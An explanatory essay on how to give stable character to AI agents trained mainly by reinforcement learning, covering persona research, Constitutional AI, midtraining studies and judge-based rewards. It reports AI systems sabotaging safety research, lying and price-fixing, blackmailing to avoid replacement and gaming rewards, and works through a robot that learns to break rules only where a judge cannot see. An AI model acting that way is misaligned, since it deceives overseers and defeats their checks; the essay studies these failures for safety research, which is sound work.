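# How to give a stable character to AI agents trained mainly on experience

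## What character means and why experience-trained agents may lack one

An AI agent is a software system that acts to complete a task, such as writing and running code, steering a robot or playing a game. Its character is the set of dispositions, such as honesty or care for others, that show across many situations and let an observer predict what the agent will do in new ones. People make similar predictions about each other. Someone who has seen a colleague return an overpayment and admit mistakes can guess how that colleague would behave if given the keys to the safe. Saying that an agent has a character does not imply that it has feelings or is conscious.

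Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have a fair amount of character in this sense, and most of it seems to come from human writing. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text before shaping it into an assistant. Some researchers now want to use little or no human text and instead build experience-trained agents, which get their abilities mainly from acting and receiving rewards, and much less from imitating people. Such an agent might become very capable without ever encountering an honest person, even in text. Something else would then have to make it honest and keep it honest. An anchor is whatever a proposal relies on to establish an agent's character and keep it stable.

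### Learning from text and learning from reward

Building a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human text. The training procedure gives the model the opening of a document, compares its guess about the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the guess. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples of what good prediction requires. One is a document that opens with a multiplication, 347 × 28, and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the method of long multiplication. Another is a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce that turn of events, a model has to keep track of what Linda and David each know and want.

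In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. For example, a program that learns the board game Go from nothing starts by making random moves. In the simplest version, training makes the moves of a won game somewhat more probable and those of a lost game somewhat less probable. Over a very large number of games, the program gets good without anyone showing it a good move.

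The reward function is the rule or program that scores what the agent does during training. For Go a single line suffices: plus one for a won game, minus one for a lost one, zero for every move before the end. People write the reward function, and it stays outside the agent. The value function is inside. It is the agent's own learned estimate of future reward, which it uses to choose between plans. In symbols, the value of a situation $s$ is

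$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

where the $r$'s are the rewards still to come, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways things might go. In Go, with $\gamma$ set to 1, a position worth 0.8 is one from which the program expects to win nine games in ten. No reward ever arrives in the middle of a game, and yet the program can prefer one middle-game move to another.

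If an experience-trained agent has a character, it lies in what the agent has learned. Designers can switch off the reward function when training ends, and the agent will still act on what it learned. That may be an explicit value function or, in some RL systems, only learned habits about which action to favour.

### Where an assistant's character comes from

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call their account the persona selection model. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters, robots from science fiction and earlier chatbots. In post-training, developers reward good answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and discourage bad ones. They argue that this refines the model's picture of the Assistant persona, but that the model is still simulating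 a character. A user who talks to Claude is therefore talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks and colleagues say the idea isn't new, as other writers had put it forward since at least 2022.

The account makes a testable prediction. If post-training rewards a certain answer to a certain input, the Assistant should become generally more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in matters unrelated to the training example.

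Something like this does happen, in results known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, describes a similar case. After training that taught Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Cheating on code has no logical connection to ruling the world, but in the human record, the sort of person who cheats is more likely to be willing to seize power.

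An experiment that prevented the misalignment supports this explanation. Researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The second model may have simply learned to write bad code on request, which would explain why it doesn't misbehave elsewhere, but not why training on unrequested bad code leads a model to talk of conquest.

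Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, each active only occasionally. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other. Turning it up amplified the bad behaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. The same feature was active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters, so the narrow training had apparently strengthened a persona that the model had already learned in pretraining.

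Lu and colleagues found something similar for the good character. They identified a direction in the internal activity of several models, which they called the "Assistant Axis". The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful, professional human types. When they pushed a model towards the other end, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. The axis already existed in the pretrained models, before developers trained them to be assistants. In some conversations, such as emotional ones, models drifted along the axis and behaved less like the Assistant. This is a first hint that even a well-founded persona can be unstable.

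Tice and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining text directly. When they raised the share of text describing AI systems behaving badly, the finished assistants behaved worse. Raising the share describing good behavior made them behave better. This may be the most telling of these results about where character comes from, because the experimenters deliberately varied the text.

Marks and colleagues caution that features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later. If so, researchers studying a model's internals would find carry-over wherever they looked. Some features do appear only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than one per cent. Marks and colleagues also say they do not know how complete their account is. Still, the behavioural and internal findings agree, and they could have conflicted.

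### What the Go programs imply

All of that evidence comes from models that were pretrained on text before they learned to act. Marks and colleagues do not extend their account to networks that started from random numbers and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through RL alone, with no human games to copy. These networks have some agency, which roughly means having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. But they had no pretraining to draw personas from, so Marks and colleagues conclude that their agency is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". A shoggoth is a tentacled alien creature, and people in the field use it as an image for an AI system whose goals and psychology need not resemble anything human.

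The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it rules out only one source of character. An agent trained from scratch may still have stable dispositions. A Go program has nobody to lie to or care for, so its games could hardly reveal honesty or kindness even if it had them. But it does have a style of play, which is a modest kind of disposition, since it shows in new positions and an expert can learn to predict it.

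A self-taught agent has no reason to develop traits in the combinations people expect. In human writing, someone who is scrupulous about money also tends to keep promises, and a model trained on that writing learns the correlation. Such correlations are why a little training on insecure code could do so much damage, and why a modest amount of post-training can give an assistant decent manners across a huge range of topics. Both effects should weaken in an agent trained without human text. If such an agent learned to cheat at one task, there would be no persona-based reason to expect malice elsewhere. A designer who taught it honesty at one task would likewise need some other reason to expect honesty elsewhere.

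### Three things that "trained mainly on experience" can mean

How serious this problem is depends on how much text an agent is trained on at the start, and agents described as "trained mainly on experience" start with quite different amounts.

An agent trained mainly on experience can mean a language model with very heavy RL. Such a model goes through full pretraining, where it learns the full range of personas, and then spends a large and growing part of its training on tasks with rewards. Existing assistants are already moving in this direction. Anthropic notes that the scale of post-training rose substantially during 2025 and expects it to keep rising. Whether personas still explain such a model's behaviour once RL dominates is disputed, though Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account predicted less well at the end of 2025 than before.

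"Trained mainly on experience" can also describe a hybrid, which starts with a small amount of human data and then learns mostly from experience. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a small-scale example. As MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts, AlphaGo learned by studying games that humans had played, while its successor AlphaZero taught itself. A general-purpose hybrid would start with human text instead of human games. It might inherit a few personas from that text, or faint ones, or lose them early in training, but there is very little evidence about which would happen.

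Finally, an experience-trained agent can mean one trained without text, which learns everything from its own actions, like a general version of AlphaZero. The persona selection model doesn't apply to such an agent, because it has learned no personas from text for later training to select.

David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, is trying to build the text-free kind. According to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*), his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), and it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September it confirmed that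 it had hired six people as cofounders, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. The British government has also invested through Sovereign AI, which backs AI companies in the country.

Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver is scaling RL with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". They write on behalf of Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round and so has a stake in its success. They think an agent trained this way could rediscover language itself, and they cite Go as evidence. They say that when DeepMind removed the human games from AlphaGo's training to make AlphaGo Zero, the program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000, and it played with "somewhat non-human mannerisms". That is good evidence that human data can hold a learner back in a closed game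 with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but it isn't evidence about how an agent would treat people. An agent that has to rediscover language would presumably also have to rediscover norms such as keeping promises.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, started a second company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, to do so (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab, which is in Toronto, aims to develop algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet*). Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that learns and plans on 20 watts of power.

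Oak Lab is harder to classify than Ineffable. Its stated aims focus more on agents learning all the time than on what they may have read beforehand. Sutton sees little value in imitation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". But an agent that trained on some text and then learned on the job for years would satisfy much of what they ask for. Silver and Sutton's joint paper on an "era of experience", summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, also leaves room for a hybrid, since it predicts agents that learn primarily from experience.

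Both companies have commented on character, though only indirectly. A Wired interview of April 2026, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, raises the worry that an agent like Silver's might solve problems in ways that conflict with human values. Silver replies that he will develop the agent inside simulations, where his team can watch how it treats others, including beings less intelligent than itself. Watching the agent is useful for finding out what character it has, but it does not replace an anchor, which is supposed to give the agent a character.

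Sutton and Javed's own views make the reply look even weaker. They believe that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. If they are right, an agent that behaves well in a simulation has done so in a simpler world than the one it will eventually act in.

Their remedy, continual learning, creates another difficulty, because an agent that keeps learning may not keep the disposition it had when it was tested. In *The Oak Architecture*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Sutton described a design in which all of the agent's components learn continually. Each learned weight has its own rate of change, which the system also learns, and the agent keeps constructing new abstractions and setting itself subtasks based on them. A developer of today's assistants can test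 a fixed version for weeks before releasing it, but an Oak agent that passed every test in March would be somewhat different by June. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, is "totally curable". Even if he is right about skills, an agent's disposition could change without the agent forgetting anything, because it could learn from new experience that a different disposition earns more reward.

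### How reward can go wrong

Two well-known failures make it hard to give an agent good character just by rewarding good conduct. An imaginary tutor can illustrate both. The tutor is an agent that teaches schoolchildren and earns reward when their exam marks go up.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. An AI tutor rewarded for its pupils' marks might find a leaked copy of the exam and drill them on the questions. Their marks and the tutor's reward would rise, but the pupils would understand no more than before. The tutor would have learned what the reward function scores, so the fault would lie in the scoring.

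Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose a tutor was trained only with keen pupils, who were happiest when they finally grasped a proof, and the exam was sound and nobody leaked it. A tutor that had learned to make pupils happy would have given the same lessons and earned the same reward as one that had learned to make them understand, so nobody could have distinguished them from the reward records. But with a new pupil who would be happiest if somebody else did his homework, the first tutor would hand over the answers, while the second would explain the exercise again.

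A persona gives some protection against both failures. A language model that simulates a decent teacher can predict fairly well what such a teacher would do about leaked exams and idle pupils, even if its training never covered either. The protection is far from complete, since language models also game their rewards. But a tutor trained without text has only its history of rewards to guide it, and in both cases that history either misleads it or offers no guidance.

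### Three tests of stable character

The three tests that follow are meant for comparing the anchors. None of the authors discussed so far proposed them, and other people might reasonably define them differently.

The first test is whether the trait appears in situations that training didn't cover. A tutor that is truthful about algebra should also be truthful about a pupil's chances of getting into medical school. Agents typically fail this test through goal misgeneralisation. The evidence for the persona selection model suggests that training on text helps a good deal, because it ties traits together across situations.

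The next test is whether the trait persists through further training on something else. An agent that never stops learning faces this test continually. Language models do not do very well on it. In emergent misalignment, for example, a small amount of narrow training disrupts an assistant's whole character.

The test of temptation is whether the trait holds when the agent would gain by breaking it. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, the developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The business was not real and the instructions named profit as the aim, which may excuse some of this, but people find out whether somebody is honest under roughly those conditions. The hardest form of the test is an opposing reward, which is a reward in training for behaviour that the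 agent's character training forbids. Each lapse then makes the next one more likely.

A trait might pass one of these tests and fail another. It might appear in every situation but disappear in the next round of training, or survive years of training that never penalized it. A language model passing is some evidence about heavy-RL language models, weaker evidence about hybrids, and perhaps no evidence about text-free agents.

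### Four candidate anchors

Developers could write a constitution, which sets out the values and rules they want the agent to hold, and base the reward on how a judge model scores the agent's behaviour against it. Silver and Sutton would use grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences in the world, such as an exam result or a user's report of pain, and would have users and communities correct the reward function when it goes wrong. Researchers who draw on brain science would build social drives into the reward function, so that the agent finds other people's welfare or approval rewarding in itself. Or developers could keep language pretraining as the starting point, so that the agent has a stock of human characters before it begins learning by trial and error.

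## A written constitution turned into a reward

The strongest argument for having a judge score an agent against a constitution is that people can read the constitution. The usual way to shape an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the assistant is trained to give the kind they prefer. This takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Companies often keep them private, but publishing them would not help much, because nobody can read that many and describe the overall behaviour they favour. A teacher or a member of parliament can read a constitution, find the sentence about children and object to it. If the objection is good, the developer rewrites the sentence and runs the judge again, without collecting new comparisons.

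A judge can also apply a text to situations that nobody foresaw. The imaginary tutor that drilled its pupils on a leaked exam had a reward function that counted only marks. To prevent the drilling in code, a programmer would have had to anticipate leaked exams. A constitution could require the tutor to help pupils understand the subject and not to cheat. A competent judge would give the drilling a low score even if the text never mentioned exams.

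### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They began with a language model that had been trained only to be helpful, so it went along with harmful requests. Their constitution was a list of about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. The researchers gave it requests designed to bring out bad behaviour. When one request asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers repeated this cycle, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a pretrained model to give the final versions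 straight away.

In the RL stage that followed, the model produced two answers to each harmful request, and a judge chose the better one according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model gives any answer a single score, which they used as the reward.

Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human ratings of harm. It also explained its objections, where Anthropic's earlier assistant had often dodged the question. The comparison favoured it a little, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Still, a short list of principles and a few worked examples had entirely replaced a large body of human ratings of harm.

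Bai and colleagues also argue that a developer cannot avoid choosing principles for a general AI system, even if the developer never writes them down. They think a wider group of people should write future versions of the principles.

### The procedure step by step

Developers have since added stages that teach a model the contents of its constitution before any judge scores the model. The procedure now has four steps.

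Whoever writes the constitution has to decide how far to rely on rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes giving the model clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good values and judgment to apply in context. Rules are easier to check, but judgment should work better in cases the rules don't cover.

Next, a language model writes many invented documents that discuss the constitution, and developers train the future assistant on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two constitutions that both favoured cream cheese over Brie, one for its affordability and the other out of loyalty to America. They trained one copy of a small language model on documents about the first constitution and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.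 The first copy then preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations were consistent with either reason, so the documents had determined what each copy learned from them.

The documents seem to work better than the same material presented as a chat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Teaching Claude Why*, and the models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately. The researchers guess that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while a chat in which the Assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself may teach the model that the Assistant makes things up.

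In the third step, developers collect questions that the constitution is relevant to and have a model answer them with the constitution in its prompt. They keep the good answers and train the model to answer the same way without the constitution. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) split their list of traits into pieces and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro invent a scenario for each. They added a critique stage to make sure that each scenario was realistic and would test the trait.

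The last step is RL with the judge's score as the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the whole procedure on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. Their constitution told the model to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. It also told the model to prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model had neither of these preferences, so if they appeared, they must have come from the training. For 60 rounds of RL, a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked answers against the constitution. The finished models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original rarely did, and they were about as good as before at science questions and at following instructions.

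The results on more serious behaviour are often impressive. Li and colleagues used a test in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Their constitution explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on documents and then on answers, one model's rate of harmful conduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent and another's from 54 to 7. Training only on answers that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. With enough of these answers, though, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may be useful partly because they reduce the number of answers needed.

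At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail in a similar test from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, which were not written to target blackmail. The improvement lasted through later RL that rewarded harmlessness, but they do not claim that this training would stop a model from learning to game rewards in an environment that encourages it to. In a related test of research sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account, since much of the good behaviour seems to belong to a particular character.

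### Whether explaining the reasons helps

The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model the reasons for its rules helps it apply them to new cases. If it does, a constitution should explain its rules rather than just list them.

Kutasov and colleagues report the most striking results in favour. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. Training on these reduced misconduct in similar tests from 22 to only 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts by instructing the AI to think carefully about ethics and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI behaved equally well in these transcripts but discussed its values more often. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

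They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set contained 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with 85 million in the largest set of transcripts. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

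These comparisons do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, since an instruction to reflect and be transparent changes more about an answer than whether it includes an explanation. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of three constitutions with the same five rules. One stated little beyond the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one used the same number of words for more detailed subrules. Both longer versions improved behaviour in the email test, so part of the benefit comes simply from saying more. Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. In one model this happened 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. In the other, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

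Khursheed and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They compared three constitutions: one with bare rules, one telling the model to obey the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one deriving the other rules from loyalty to America. The models learned to cite these reasons when asked, but they differed little in honesty or harmful conduct. Khursheed's team did only one training run per constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Loyalty to America was also a poor reason. On that reasoning, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which gives little guidance when nobody's trust is at stake. A better explanation may help, such as the one Li and colleagues gave of why the forbidden conduct was a mistake.

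Models learn a rule much less well from descriptions of it, with or without reasons, than from examples of it in action. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading port where an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages under a charter of seven clauses. They trained models on documents covering all seven clauses, then on examples demonstrating only five. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, the documents raised one model's compliance from 19 to 53 per cent and another's from 26 to 37. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second experiment, with an imaginary programming language, training on some of the rules made the models follow the remaining ones less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that even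 later training on ordinary maths and coding can weaken the effect of documents about well-behaved AIs.

On balance, reasons probably help, especially to discourage an agent from reading its rules too narrowly, and they work best alongside examples. But in all these experiments, the model learned the reasons by reading them.

### When the agent has no language

A warehouse robot might learn to move boxes by trial and error without ever processing a word of text. Its developers could still write a constitution, but they couldn't train the robot on documents about it, because the robot can't read, or on model answers, because it can't answer questions. That leaves only two of the four steps, writing the constitution and RL.

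Reasons in the constitution can still help the judge, because it receives the text. A judge given the reason robots must keep off the staff walkway will score an unusual case more sensibly, such as a robot that crosses it to avoid hitting somebody. But the robot receives only a number. It gets minus ten for driving along the walkway, and must learn from many such scores what to avoid. "Keep away from people" would fit the scores, and so might "keep off the yellow floor". When a person steps off the walkway, only the first rule would keep the robot away from them. Learning the second rule would be goal misgeneralisation again, and a well-written constitution does not prevent it, since the robot never receives the text.

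Some evidence shows what the judge's reward contributes by itself, but it comes only from language models. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, lying on a test of honesty fell after the training on documents and answers, then returned to nearly its original rate after RL with the judge. Two of the three models also ended up somewhat more likely than the original to take harmful actions in a test much like the email one. By contrast, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved dozens of measures of good behaviour, well beyond the areas covered in training. But those models had read a vast amount of human text, so a reward for honest medical advice may have strengthened the persona of an honest adviser, which the robot doesn't have.

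The judge's job also becomes harder. It can see all of an assistant's answer, which is text, but the robot produces motor commands and camera images, which somebody must either convert into a description or pass to a model that accepts images. Much information is lost in the process. A camera shows that a box is on the shelf but not that the vase inside is broken. A robot that stops near a worker may be letting her pass, or it may have learned to wait until she can't see it. The judge could look for a clue in an assistant's written reasoning, but the robot's plans are patterns of numbers that no judge has been taught to read.

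A judge can fail after a much smaller change in the material it judges. Kutasov and colleagues chose their transcripts, which were in English, with the preference model that Anthropic was then using for training on human feedback. This worked even worse than filtering by conduct alone. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave when it acts on its own. Text-trained moral judges have steered agents in games, so this approach can work in simple worlds, but in a warehouse there are many more ways to do something wrong without it showing in the record.

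Another difficulty is that a robot adjusts its motors many times a second, and a large language model is too slow and expensive to score every adjustment. It would have to score a clip of the robot's work or a whole shift instead. The robot's value function would then have to estimate which of several thousand movements caused a low score.

### When a forbidden shortcut pays

The robot also has to move boxes, so the judge's score can only be part of its reward. A simple way to combine the two is

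$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda J$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is a number that the developers choose to set how much the score counts. Suppose a forbidden shortcut raises the task reward by $g$. The judge notices it with probability $p$, and then deducts $c$ from its score. On average, the shortcut changes the total by $g - \lambda p c$, so it pays whenever

$$g > \lambda p c.$$

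Suppose the shortcut is the staff walkway. Using it earns the robot 3 extra points per trip, the judge deducts 10 points when it detects this, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the judge detects half of these trips, the expected penalty is 5 points per trip, so the robot scores higher on the permitted route. But during its trials the robot will sometimes use a stretch of walkway behind a tall shelf, where the camera captures little and the judge detects only 8 trips in 100.

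| Situation | $\lambda$ | $p$ | Expected penalty $\lambda p c$ | Gain $g$ | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway in full view | 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3 | No |
| Walkway behind the shelf | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 3 | Yes, by 2.2 points |
| Behind the shelf, judge's score counts more | 5 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 3 | No |

With $\lambda$ at 1, training makes trips in full view rarer and trips behind the shelf more common. The robot learns to keep off the walkway only where the camera can see it, even though the constitution forbids both kinds of trip and the judge interprets it correctly.

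Raising $\lambda$ looks like the obvious solution, but a judge also makes false accusations. Suppose it wrongly penalises 5 per cent of permitted trips. These now carry an expected penalty too, and what deters the robot is the difference between the two rates. With $q$ as the rate of false accusations, the shortcut pays whenever

$$g > \lambda (p - q) c.$$

Behind the shelf, $\lambda$ must therefore exceed 3 / (0.03 × 10), which is 10. If a permitted trip earns 4 points for the task, it would lose 5 points on average to false accusations at that setting. The robot would do best to stay in its dock, where it earns nothing but risks no penalty. With these numbers, no value of $\lambda$ gives a robot that both works and obeys, so the developers need a better camera or a better judge. Cancelling all reward for any trip the judge rejects would also fail, because the shortcut would still average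 0.92 × 7, or about 6.4 points, against 3.8 for the permitted route.

Even if the judge catches every violation, the penalty can be too small to outweigh the gain. A penalty of 10 deters a shortcut worth 3 but not one worth 30, and a more capable robot may find the second kind. So even with a judge that can recognise unforeseen violations, somebody still has to set the penalty high enough to outweigh unforeseen gains.

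The inequality describes which actions increase reward, but an agent won't necessarily take all of them. A language model with a decent persona may never try the walkway, or may try it so rarely that training has little to reinforce. But the robot began with random movements, so it will try the walkway sooner or later.

### Code, judges and capable agents

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, doubts that a judge could keep such an agent's character stable. He expects the most powerful future systems to be "brain-like", meaning that they learn their behaviour continually from reward rather than by imitating text. He argues that programmers write reward functions in a language such as Python, and that the agent's desires are shaped by what the code rewards, whatever the programmers intended. One of his examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

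Supporters of a constitution can reply that the reward function could call a language model. A single line of code could send the camera record and the constitution to the model and return the model's score, so the reward would depend on what the constitution's words mean. Byrnes considers a similar idea, in which the programmers train a classifier on behaviour that people consider good or bad and use the classifier as the reward function. His answer would apply to a language model too.

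Byrnes thinks learned judges work for assistants only because training optimises so lightly against them. Pretraining has already supplied the behaviour, and the judge's score is "a gentle thumb on the scale" that favours some of it. Developers often also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually the one it started as. A brain-like agent has to build all of its behaviour from reward, so it must optimise much harder, and he expects it to find whatever mistakes the judge makes. He adds that nobody can tell from a judge's scores whether an agent has learned not to do bad things or has learned not to get caught. The robot behind the shelf is a small example of the second.

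Byrnes also considers the objection that language models that optimise too hard against a judge tend to produce harmless gibberish, such as the word "bean" over and over. He replies that this reflects how weak current RL is. Training on human feedback generally makes a language model less capable, while the RL he has in mind would make an agent more capable, and the agent would skilfully exploit the judge's mistakes. This part of his argument concerns a kind of algorithm that, as he says, nobody has invented yet. His claim that strong optimisation spoils a learned judge has better support, because researchers have measured the effect in language models.

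### What happens when training leans too hard on a judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) is the classic study of what happens to the quality people care about as a model is trained to score higher with a learned reward model. Asking people at every stage would have taken too many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, called proxies, to predict its choices. The proxies were imperfect copies of the gold standard, much as an ordinary reward model is an imperfect copy of human opinion. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold standard scored its outputs.

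That score rose at first and later fell. It did so under RL and also under a simpler method, in which the model writes several answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes best. For RL the curve has the form

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in the gold-standard score. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to nothing at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. Beyond that point the optimised model is worse than the one the developers began with.

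Doing without a separate reward model does not solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. They used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, and the same formula fitted well. One trick the models learned was to write longer answers. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

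Training the judge on more data should move the peak further out, but it is hard to say by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't calculate how many more examples would make a given amount of training safe.

All of these results concern language models and judges trained on preferences, like the one in Constitutional AI. A current language model that rereads the constitution for each judgment is probably a better judge, and it may be possible to optimize an agent much further against it before the agent's behavior starts to get worse. But it still makes mistakes, and RL rewards an agent for finding them.

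For an agent without language, the starting point may be the greatest difficulty. A KL penalty protects an assistant by keeping it close to the model it started from, which is already competent and fairly decent. The robot starts from random movements, and a penalty that kept it close to those would keep it useless. It has to change a great deal under pressure from the judge. Developers could measure the distance from a later version that people have tested, and let the robot change a little at a time, but many small changes can still add up to behavior far from anything that people tested.

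They could also keep improving the judge as the agent finds its mistakes. This may well work for the warehouse, where somebody can notice tyre marks behind the shelf and put up another camera. But it would stop working in cases like the one Byrnes uses to argue against having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. Every decision it makes rests on what it learned in those months. A supervisor that sees only one decision cannot tell whether it is good, and would have to redo most of the project to find out.

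## Rewards from the world, corrected by users and communities

A supervisor who cannot follow six months of an AI's planning can still see whether the company it planned makes money. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose training agents in roughly this way. Rewards would measure what an agent's actions lead to, and users could correct the reward function when they dislike the results.

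For an agent without language, correcting rewards with user feedback has a clear advantage over a constitution. The judge in the warehouse could not tell from the camera record that the vase inside a box was broken. The customer finds the damage when she opens the box, and her complaint can lower the robot's reward even though the robot cannot read it.

### Opinions and consequences

Silver and Sutton call the usual method "human prejudgement". An expert judges a health assistant's advice or a science agent's proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. Training on human comparisons of answers works this way, and so does Constitutional AI, although a model does much of the judging there. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent gets no reward for a strategy that is better than the expert realises. If strong players had scored AlphaZero's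 moves by how good they looked, the program might never have found the new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

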